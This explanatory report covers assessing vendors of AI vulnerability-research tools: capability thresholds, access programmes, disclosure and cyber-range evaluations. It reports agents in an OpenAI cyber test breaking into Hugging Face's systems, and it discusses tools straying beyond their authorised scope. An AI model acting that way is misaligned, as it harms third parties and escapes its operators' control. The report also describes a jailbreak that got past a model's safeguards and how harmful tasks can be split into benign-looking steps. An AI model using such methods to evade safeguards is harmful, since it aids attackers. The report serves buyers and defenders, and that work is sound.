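# Assessing vendors of AI vulnerability-research tools: capability thresholds, access controls and disclosure

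## What these tools do and what a vendor assessment is for

An AI vulnerability-research tool uses an AI model to search software or networks for security flaws, and often exploits the flaws to confirm them. Organisations buy such tools to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does. In a vendor assessment, a buyer reviews a supplier and its product before purchase and at intervals afterwards. For most software, the review centres on how well the supplier will protect the buyer's data. The buyer of a vulnerability-research tool has more to check, because a tool that can find a way into the buyer's computers can also find a way into other people's.

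In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that they had thousands of findings they believed to be of high or critical severity. The count is Anthropic's own and partly an extrapolation, because hired experts had reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of those. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

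### One flaw from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses the weakness. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day as long as the software's maintainers do not know of it and so have no fix for it.

One zero-day had been in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, for 17 years. The code that handles certain requests for shared files copied part of each incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. An attacker who sent an oversized message could take control of the server.

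To find flaws of this sort, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code into a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. They then started Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model read files and run commands, and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code for a possible weakness, ran the program to test it, and wrote a report if the test confirmed it. The team gave each report to another copy and asked whether the flaw was real and interesting. The FreeBSD search took several hours and covered hundreds of files.

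A suspected flaw in code needs proof, usually a proof of concept, which is a small program that triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the system. For memory-handling errors, standard checking software can confirm such a crash with almost no false alarms. There is no such test for logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, so the researchers could not validate the model's findings of this kind with the same confidence.

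The team had also asked the model to write exploits so that they could report the most serious flaws first. After that request, no person helped find the flaw or write the exploit. Exploits can help defenders as well as attackers. From the source code alone, the researchers might have concluded that FreeBSD's built-in protections would stop an attack, and only a working exploit showed that those protections did not apply to this piece of code.

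People then handled the report. The maintainers received and acknowledged it on 19 March 2026, according to Anthropic's published record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*. Nicholas Carlini wrote in the covering email that he had used a language model to find the bug but had validated it himself. He was about 99 per cent sure but still uneasy, because such an obvious flaw should have been found long before. He proposed enlarging the memory space. In *rpcsec_gss*, the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) instead added a check that the message fits before the system copies it.

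The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss*, dated 26 March 2026, lists every supported version as affected and credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The advisory is inconsistent about whether the attacker must log in, which affects the severity. Its impact paragraph refers to an "authenticated user", but according to its description of the problem, markj's note and Anthropic's record, the attack works without any login.

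Once the patch was out, the flaw was no longer a zero-day, but every server that had not yet installed the patch was still exposed, and attackers could learn where to look from what had been published. Calif's *MAD Bugs*, a blog post by outside security researchers, reports that they asked Claude on 29 March to write an exploit for the flaw in the advisory and had a working one that afternoon, after about four hours of the model's working time. Anthropic published its own full report on 2 June.

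An AI tool can take a larger part in the repair than it did here. Anthropic also described a collaboration with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three researchers confirmed the flaw and filed it with a patch written by Claude. Mozilla then encouraged them to send further findings in bulk without validating each one, and they submitted 112 reports in all. People therefore choose how much human checking a tool's findings get before they reach the maintainer, and a buyer can ask what a vendor has chosen.

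### Model, harness and product

The FreeBSD search depended on both a model and a harness. The model is the trained system that produces text and code. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. In this search, it comprised Claude Code, the container, the ranking of files, the parallel copies and the final check. A product adds what a customer needs to use both, such as an interface, permission settings, logs and contract terms.

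Changing only the model can greatly change what a product can do. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit the Firefox flaws it had found. It succeeded in two cases over several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences. Carlini and colleagues re-ran the experiment with Mythos Preview and obtained 181 working exploits. The harness matters too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic credits part of the Firefox results to "task verifiers", tools that give the model feedback on whether its output has achieved the goal, but it reports no comparison with and without them. An assessor needs the name and version of the model and a description of the harness, because a finding about one combination may not hold for another.

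Up to three organisations are involved in these layers. The model developer trains the model, the tool vendor builds a product on it, and the buyer uses the product. The developer and vendor may be the same company. OpenAI, for example, develops the GPT models and offers Codex Security, which looks for flaws in a customer's code, tests them in isolation and proposes patches for human review. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) also names separate security vendors that the company works with, including Snyk, Semgrep and Socket.

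A vendor's permission to use a model does not automatically extend to its customers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised on 6 October 2026, approval to use the models for advanced security work covers only what the company calls internal use. Internal use means work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as looking for flaws in other people's software under their reward schemes or reporting flaws privately to those who can fix them, provided the organisation does this independently and not for a client. A vendor needs a further approval for each service or product it offers customers. It can apply to run a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed, or to sell a constrained product for defensive work, whose users neither direct the model nor see its raw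 output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI's help pages from June 2026 likewise said that trusted access may not extend to third-party customers or to traffic from downstream products.

A vendor may truthfully claim approved access and still have no right to pass that access on. The buyer should ask for the approval that covers the product on offer. Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal from the programme, and a vendor that loses its model may be unable to keep supplying its product.

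### Dual-use work and its neighbours

Security work is dual-use when it is useful for both defence and attack, and when watching every step of it would not show which one the person intends. The second condition matters more, because almost any tool can be used for harm. The search for vulnerabilities meets both conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that the ability to identify a weakness serves both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the defender who wants to patch it first.

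Writing exploits is also dual-use, though this is open to dispute. AISLE, a vendor of a competing tool, describes autonomous exploit generation as "primarily an offensive capability". AISLE had a reason to play the ability down, because it was conceding that it did not claim to match Mythos Preview in exploit writing. The FreeBSD case is evidence against AISLE's description, because the exploit there settled how serious the flaw was. Still, exploit writing favours attackers more than flaw-finding does, because an attacker needs an exploit and a maintainer can often repair a flaw without one.

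Dual-use work falls between two kinds of task that are easier to judge. The first is everyday defence, which includes reviewing one's own code, patching known issues and sorting security alerts. Anthropic requires no verification before its models help with these tasks. The second is work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described such activities as "almost always used maliciously", and the safeguards blocked them even for approved users. The same document placed exploitation and the building of offensive tools between these two kinds. The safeguards blocked this work by default, but defenders could apply for access. Anthropic has since introduced several access tiers, which are levels of permission tied to verification, but it still prohibits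 extortion and the mass destruction of data in all of them.

Three requests show how well this sorting holds up.

Explaining a patch is an everyday defensive task because everyone who runs the affected software has reason to want the explanation. The patch is already public, and refusing to explain it would mostly hurt people trying to protect themselves. The explanation can still help attackers. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug", and Calif's exploit shows how easily a patch can lead to an attack. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay by the AI security company Irregular, suggests drawing the line at the next step, writing exploits. A developer might refuse to write them for a newly published flaw but permit them for old flaws that most systems should already have patched.

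OpenAI published its models' answers to a request for a proof of concept showing that a known vulnerability in a web framework could be exploited. With default settings, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With the settings for verified defenders, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live target, GPT-5.5 declined even with those settings, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for specialised authorised work, complied. OpenAI says it trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. Each request was worded the same way across settings, and the answers differed because OpenAI knew different things about the people asking.

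An open request to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, needs no such inquiry. But Irregular observes that a person can break a harmful task into steps that each look benign. Its example is a port scanner, a program that looks for open entrances to a computer, which consists of a script that lists numbers and some code that connects to one of them. Other requests are recognizably harmful on their own, such as one to apply non-standard encryption to large parts of a file system. The far category therefore describes the work clearly but is less reliable for filtering single messages.

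The dual-use case depends on intent and authorisation, and a person can have one without the other. Intent is what a person means to do with the result. Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to give it, and in OpenAI's terms it extends to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. A well-meaning researcher who probes a hospital's servers uninvited lacks authorisation, while an employee authorised to test the company's own network may have bad intent, such as planning to sell the results. OpenAI counts both as abuse, along with work that exceeds the permission granted. Anthropic supports the search for vulnerabilities "with the system owner's consent".

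The text of a request rarely proves the user's intent or authorization. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to patch the code or someone planning to break in. Someone who doesn't own the code can also write "my". Evidence has to come from outside the conversation, including who the user is, which systems the tool can reach, and who signed the permission to test them. Some of that evidence is available only to the buyer. For example, a developer can verify that an account belongs to a real company, but can't directly see whether the company's security team agreed to a particular test.

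### What an ordinary assessment asks

The usual review of an AI supplier does not go this far. In a typical guide for security teams, by the advisory firm RockCyber, the buyer asks where data goes, whether the vendor trains models on it, how long the vendor keeps it, and which other companies handle it. The guide also covers certification, especially SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's internal controls, and warns that the report may not cover the AI feature. For continuity, the buyer asks about uptime, a fallback if the model provider fails, and notice before the vendor changes the model.

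Much of this also applies to vulnerability-research tools. RockCyber advises buyers to label each of a vendor's claims as verified, partly verified or merely asserted, and then to approve, approve with conditions in the contract, run a limited pilot, or decline. It also tells them to ask which actions a tool can take without human approval. But the firm defines the goal as learning what the AI does to "your data, your users, and your obligations". It is concerned with the buyer, the buyer's customers and the people the buyer makes decisions about.

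In an opinion article for TechRadar, a security engineer complains that buyers of security products judge AI tools as they would any scanner, by benchmark results, false alarms, supported programming languages, deployment and cost. None of these criteria covers whether a product can work out how to exploit the vulnerabilities it finds.

Both lists omit harm to people outside the contract. Between 19 and 26 March 2026, everyone who ran an affected FreeBSD server depended on Anthropic and the maintainers to keep the flaw private. These people had signed no contract, and checking how a vendor stores its customer's data would not have covered their interests. A vendor assessment for these tools should establish, from evidence, what harm the product could do to such people, what prevents it, and which preventive measures are the buyer's responsibility. The answers depend on how capable the model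 is and how the harm could occur. Developers measure a model's capability against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to further tests or safeguards.

### Four routes to harm

A user with a valid account may misuse the tool by using it against a target of their own choosing or by keeping a finding to sell. The tool may not detect this, because legitimate and malicious requests look alike. The main defences are verifying users before they get access and monitoring them afterwards. The buyer shares responsibility for both because it hands out the accounts.

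An outsider could copy a credential from a careless developer's files and gain the same abilities as the legitimate user. The risk also extends beyond the buyer's own staff. TechRadar's contributor notes that a vendor can restrict a model by policy while its support staff, contractors and integration partners all have ways into the same environment. A thief may do exactly what a dishonest employee would do, but the remedy for theft is to secure credentials and devices, since vetting users does not prevent it.

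The tool may act beyond its authorised scope, which is the set of systems and actions approved by someone entitled to permit the test. A tool told to test a company's online shop might follow a connection to the payment provider and attack that too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers' safety frameworks treat such unintended hazards separately from deliberate misuse. The danger grows with what the tool can do unaided. A tool that only reads a copy of some code can expose data, but one that can run scanners, change settings or call cloud services can damage a system before anyone has read its report.

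Finally, findings may leak before a patch exists. Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in software that other people rely on. A vendor or buyer that runs such a tool accumulates a smaller collection of unpatched findings in its reports, tickets, logs and saved prompts. Someone who stole these records could learn about the vulnerabilities without access to the model.

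## Capability thresholds for cyber attack

Model developers set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they set out how they will handle severe risks from their models. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for further tests or safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine used capability thresholds. Buyers can learn from these frameworks how much attacking ability a developer considers dangerous, and then ask whether the model in a product has reached that level.

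### Four types of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes four kinds of threshold that a developer could use to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards against cyber attack. A compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A risk threshold is a limit on risk, such as a yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would help cause a particular disaster, such as the shutdown of a power grid. A capability threshold is a specific ability, such as finding zero-days without human help.

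Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, but a model trained with more of it is not always more dangerous. A risk threshold directly addresses what people fear, but applying one requires unreliable estimates of how often attackers will try and succeed. An outcome threshold also connects the model to real harm, although realistic scenarios are hard to define and test. Most developers use capability thresholds for cyber attack because tests can show what a model does, and ability is a better guide to danger than computing power. Testers still have to choose tasks that reflect the danger. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining methods. A developer would use computing power to decide which models to examine, then compare each with a reference model to check for material changes in ability.

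The types overlap in practice. The Google DeepMind threshold in the table below counts as a capability threshold in the Forum's list, but a model reaches it by helping with attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm depends on probability and severity, so the company needs a risk estimate to apply the threshold.

### Help for novices and attacks without people

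Most cyber thresholds address one or both of two concerns, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The first is that AI will enable people with little security expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. This is called uplift to non-experts, where uplift means how much better a person performs a task with the AI than with the other means available. The second is that an AI system will carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Such a system could work continuously and attack many targets at once, while human attackers are limited by their skill and time.

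Many frameworks also mention the discovery of zero-days and success against well-protected targets. Developers have not agreed on what counts as good protection.

A threshold based on uplift depends on what else is available. Amazon, for example, counts only help that goes beyond public research and tools. If someone released a powerful free tool, the same model would give less uplift, even though its ability to attack hadn't changed. Thresholds for autonomous attack avoid this problem because they describe what the system does alone.

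The Forum reports that frameworks generally do not deal with highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. This leaves a gap for buyers, because the typical user of a vulnerability-research tool is a security professional. Buyers can learn little from a threshold for novices about what a dishonest employee could do with the product. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, since it also covers experts who attack well-protected systems.

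The table paraphrases the main cyber thresholds of six developers as they stood in January 2026.

| Developer and level | A model reaches the level if it can... | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations | Automation |
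| OpenAI, Critical | find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Autonomous attack |
| Meta, three outcomes | break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish; find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders patch them; or cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | Automation and scale |
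| Microsoft, High | give people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Uplift |
| Microsoft, Critical | give people of low skill meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enable well-resourced experts to carry out novel, effective attacks on hardened targets | Uplift to novices and experts |
| Amazon | give a moderately skilled person material help in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Uplift |
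| Google DeepMind, level 1 | give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | Uplift, judged by expected harm |
| Anthropic, before its 2026 rewrite | significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both, provisionally |

OpenAI was still using its wording in September 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the table shows only its earlier position. Because companies revise their frameworks, a buyer should ask each developer for the version in force.

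Even that earlier position was weaker than it appears in the Forum's table, which lists it as a threshold like the others. In version 2.2 of its policy, quoted by METR, Anthropic described cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation and wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present". The company promised to test its models and keep assessing the risk, but it did not tie the ability to any particular safeguard, so a buyer who relied on the table would have credited it with a commitment it had not made.

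### OpenAI's classifications from High to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High is for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is for models that could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

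For a High model, the framework requires OpenAI to have security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, even one it does not plan to release, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

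When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in cybersecurity. By December it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High as a precaution. In March it extended this approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, as AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports.

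The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, says that as a precaution the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A High label can therefore mean either that OpenAI has shown the model has the ability or that it could not show the model lacks it, and a buyer should ask which applies.

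OpenAI did the same at the next level, Critical. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, but on 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

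By then OpenAI was also dealing with a break-in. Agents running one of its cyber tests had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened its rules for research on all its most capable models. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

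OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a file let an attacker run commands on the computer. It had also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release and launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists internal safeguards including encryption of stored copies of the model, monitoring of all its tool use, and alignment tests that could block internal use.

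On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated the model Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, as Mehraj reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI can therefore sell a model rated Critical once it is satisfied with the safeguards.

OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive ones. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task will stop if it runs through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. A buyer whose vendor uses the API should ask what happens to a half-finished test.

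### What "close to a threshold" can mean

A vendor may tell a buyer that its tool is far below a dangerous level. The claim could refer to the level the developer has declared, how close the model's measured performance is to the threshold as written, or the likely effect of the next upgrade. A tool can look safe on one of these measures and worrying on another.

The declared level is the easiest to check, because the developer has published it and is accountable for it. But it covers only that developer's model and uses its own definitions. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's capabilities resembles OpenAI's description of Critical, but OpenAI does not classify Anthropic's models. The definitions also set a high threshold for harm. A model below High could still help someone break into a single hospital, seriously affecting the hospital and a buyer whose account the attacker had used.

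An assessor can estimate the measured distance to a threshold by splitting the threshold into parts and looking for evidence of each. OpenAI's wording for Critical includes previously unknown flaws, working exploits, hardened systems, many such systems and no human intervention. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit is evidence for unknown flaws, working exploits and no human intervention. It is weak evidence about hardened systems, because FreeBSD's protections did not cover the flawed code, and it concerned one system. OpenAI's announcement about Astra contains better evidence on hardening, but it describes work on a browser, a browser component and an operating system, and a buyer would need more to support "many".

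A test score alone does not determine which capability level a model has reached. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 per cent, Astra 42.4 and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and the other two Critical, but its definition of Critical includes no pass mark for ExploitGym. OpenAI sets some scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level, then decides based on all the evidence.

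The likely effect of an upgrade matters because a contract can outlast a model. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which contestants break into a system to find hidden text, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to OpenAI figures reported by Axios. GPT-5 is a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a coding model, so specialisation may explain part of the gain. Still, OpenAI's first Critical model came only about seven months after its first High one, so a buyer who signed a one-year contract in February 2026 could have started with a High model and ended with a Critical one. A buyer can ask what level the developer expects its next model to reach, since a trend can't establish this in advance. OpenAI gave public warnings before its models reached each of the two levels.

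### Harnesses, unclassified models and swaps

A vendor may build a harness that adds abilities the developer never tested. OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing models with the best harnesses available and with almost all refusals removed. Its framework treats the results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and OpenAI reassesses a model after significant changes to how it is deployed. But OpenAI may not know what every vendor has built. For example, a harness might record each flaw it finds in a company's network and spend a week trying combinations. The model would keep its High label, while the product might do what OpenAI's wording for Critical describes. Someone would have to test the whole product to find out. A harness can also reduce what users can do, for instance by letting the model read code but never run it, in which case the declared level overstates the product's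 danger.

Other vendors build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. If no one has classified the model, it has no declared capability level, but its capability may still be high. The vendor or an outside tester can measure the model against a published threshold, such as OpenAI's High. The test also has to cover retrained versions, because further training on harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. OpenAI's framework gives such retraining as an example of what testers should do when a developer plans to release the weights. Upgrades are also harder to foresee, because anyone can improve the model without having to tell the buyer.

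A vendor may also swap models during a contract. If it moved a product from GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber, the declared level would rise from High to Critical even if the interface looked the same. If it moved to a smaller model, that model's status might be based on tests of its parent, because OpenAI does not ordinarily require additional safety measures for a model derived from one it has found to be below High, unless it has reason to believe that ability has increased significantly. In either case the vendor's old test results are for the previous version of the product, so the buyer needs notice before the swap and time to review the evidence again.

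### Who decides when the wording is vague

The company that wrote a threshold usually decides whether its model has crossed it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. They all have to interpret words such as "significantly" and "reasonably hardened", and a strict reading can delay a product. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" uplift, and that this makes companies hard to compare.

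*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called OpenAI's definition of its High level "pretty vague" and objected that it required automation, when AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work. OpenAI could answer that the definition covers anything that removes "existing bottlenecks" and mentions automation only as an example. The threshold would then cover AI that strengthens human attackers, but a reader cannot be sure which interpretation OpenAI applies. AI Lab Watch made a similar complaint about the requirement that safeguards for High models "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could apply to any dangerous capability.

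Developers can write more precise thresholds. Magic, a company that develops coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta chose the ability to find flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. Applying these thresholds requires estimating the previous cost or the human time, which is also difficult. A threshold based on a test score would be easier to apply but could soon become useless. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, and OpenAI built a new version from recent flaws because it was concerned that the old results were contaminated.

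Outsiders can audit even a vague threshold once a company publishes it, by comparing what the company said it would do with what it did. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described a revision as future work, and two weeks later it used the 2025 criteria to classify Astra. The classification seems to have come before the expected update, although OpenAI had by then published new security requirements.

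The duty to halt development is harder to audit. OpenAI paused a significant amount of work on Astra but let some continue under stricter controls. It may have kept its promise if those controls met the Critical standard. The 2025 framework did not define that standard, so an outsider may be unable to tell from the published text whether they did.

The law also gives outsiders some help. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the Code, has three cyber tiers, and its description of the highest matches the definition of Critical almost word for word. If Astra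 meets that definition, it appears to have reached the top tier, and OpenAI would need a higher one. OpenAI may have added one since May, and a regulator or a large customer could ask whether it has.

An audit of this kind can catch a company that departs from its own policy, but a company can also publish a lenient policy or change it. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A vendor's safeguards could therefore weaken while its model's declared capability level stayed the same.

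## How to judge how close a tool is to a threshold

Developers test a model to judge whether it has reached a threshold, and a buyer has to rely on the same sort of evidence. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* recounts how researchers first tested models with multiple-choice questions about security, then with challenges from hacking competitions, and most recently with simulations of whole attacks. These tests measure different abilities, so an assessor should work out which ability a threshold describes before looking at any score.

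### What each kind of test measures

Capture-the-flag exercises are simple to score, because the model has to find a piece of hidden text and its answer is either right or wrong. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that the company's models often placed in the top quarter of contests designed for people, but lagged behind the best teams on the hardest challenges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own exercises. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these exercises test one skill at a time, whereas an attacker in a company's network has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

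Vulnerability benchmarks are large sets of flaws, mostly from real software, with automatic scoring, but they don't all test the same task. CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, while ExploitGym tests whether it can turn one into a working attack. A model can be much better at the first than the second. According to OpenAI's figures, as given in VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on CyberGym and 25.95 per cent on ExploitGym, while GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 and 39.5 per cent. If a vendor quotes only the CyberGym score, the buyer learns little about how well the model writes exploits.

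A cyber range is a simulated network that the model attacks from a fixed starting point. It tests whether the model can plan, recover from mistakes and use what it learns on one machine to attack the next. Most ranges have no defenders watching and are tidier than a real company's network.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful results from a model or product and change their approach as they learn, so they can find weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's specialists needed six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried with GPT-5.5. Another team might have needed six days, or failed, so results are hard to compare. Hunts for new flaws in popular software, such as OpenAI's work on Firefox, have the same problem.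 They can prove that a model found something, but the outcome depends on the choice of target, the timing, the tools and luck, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out.

A controlled uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly divide participants of similar skill into two groups, give both the usual tools, and give one group the AI as well. If 10 of 50 novices broke into a test server with the usual tools and 25 of 50 did so with the model added, the uplift would be 30 percentage points. These trials are slow, and volunteers may not resemble real attackers, but the trials provide the most direct evidence of whether a tool has reached an uplift threshold like Microsoft's or Amazon's. AISI's ranges and Irregular's benchmarks test models working alone. In its most recent range test, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so even a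 very strong result there would not show how much uplift they provide.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

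Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower and got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

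On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research and has three separately administered groups of Windows computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to discover. The model received no login details and only one instruction, which was to take control of the research computers by recovering an administrator's scrambled password.

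Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do on its ranges.

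A misconfigured router unintentionally let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence that they can get in. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was there to respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, said the results were not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British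 companies' networks on their own.

An assessor can compare Zero Energy with the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal. Zero Energy covers the general goal and the novel methods well but hardening only in part, and the router fault makes it a weaker test of a complete attack.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts do not establish that a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Another ten might have produced one success or five. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *n* attempts, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is

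(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

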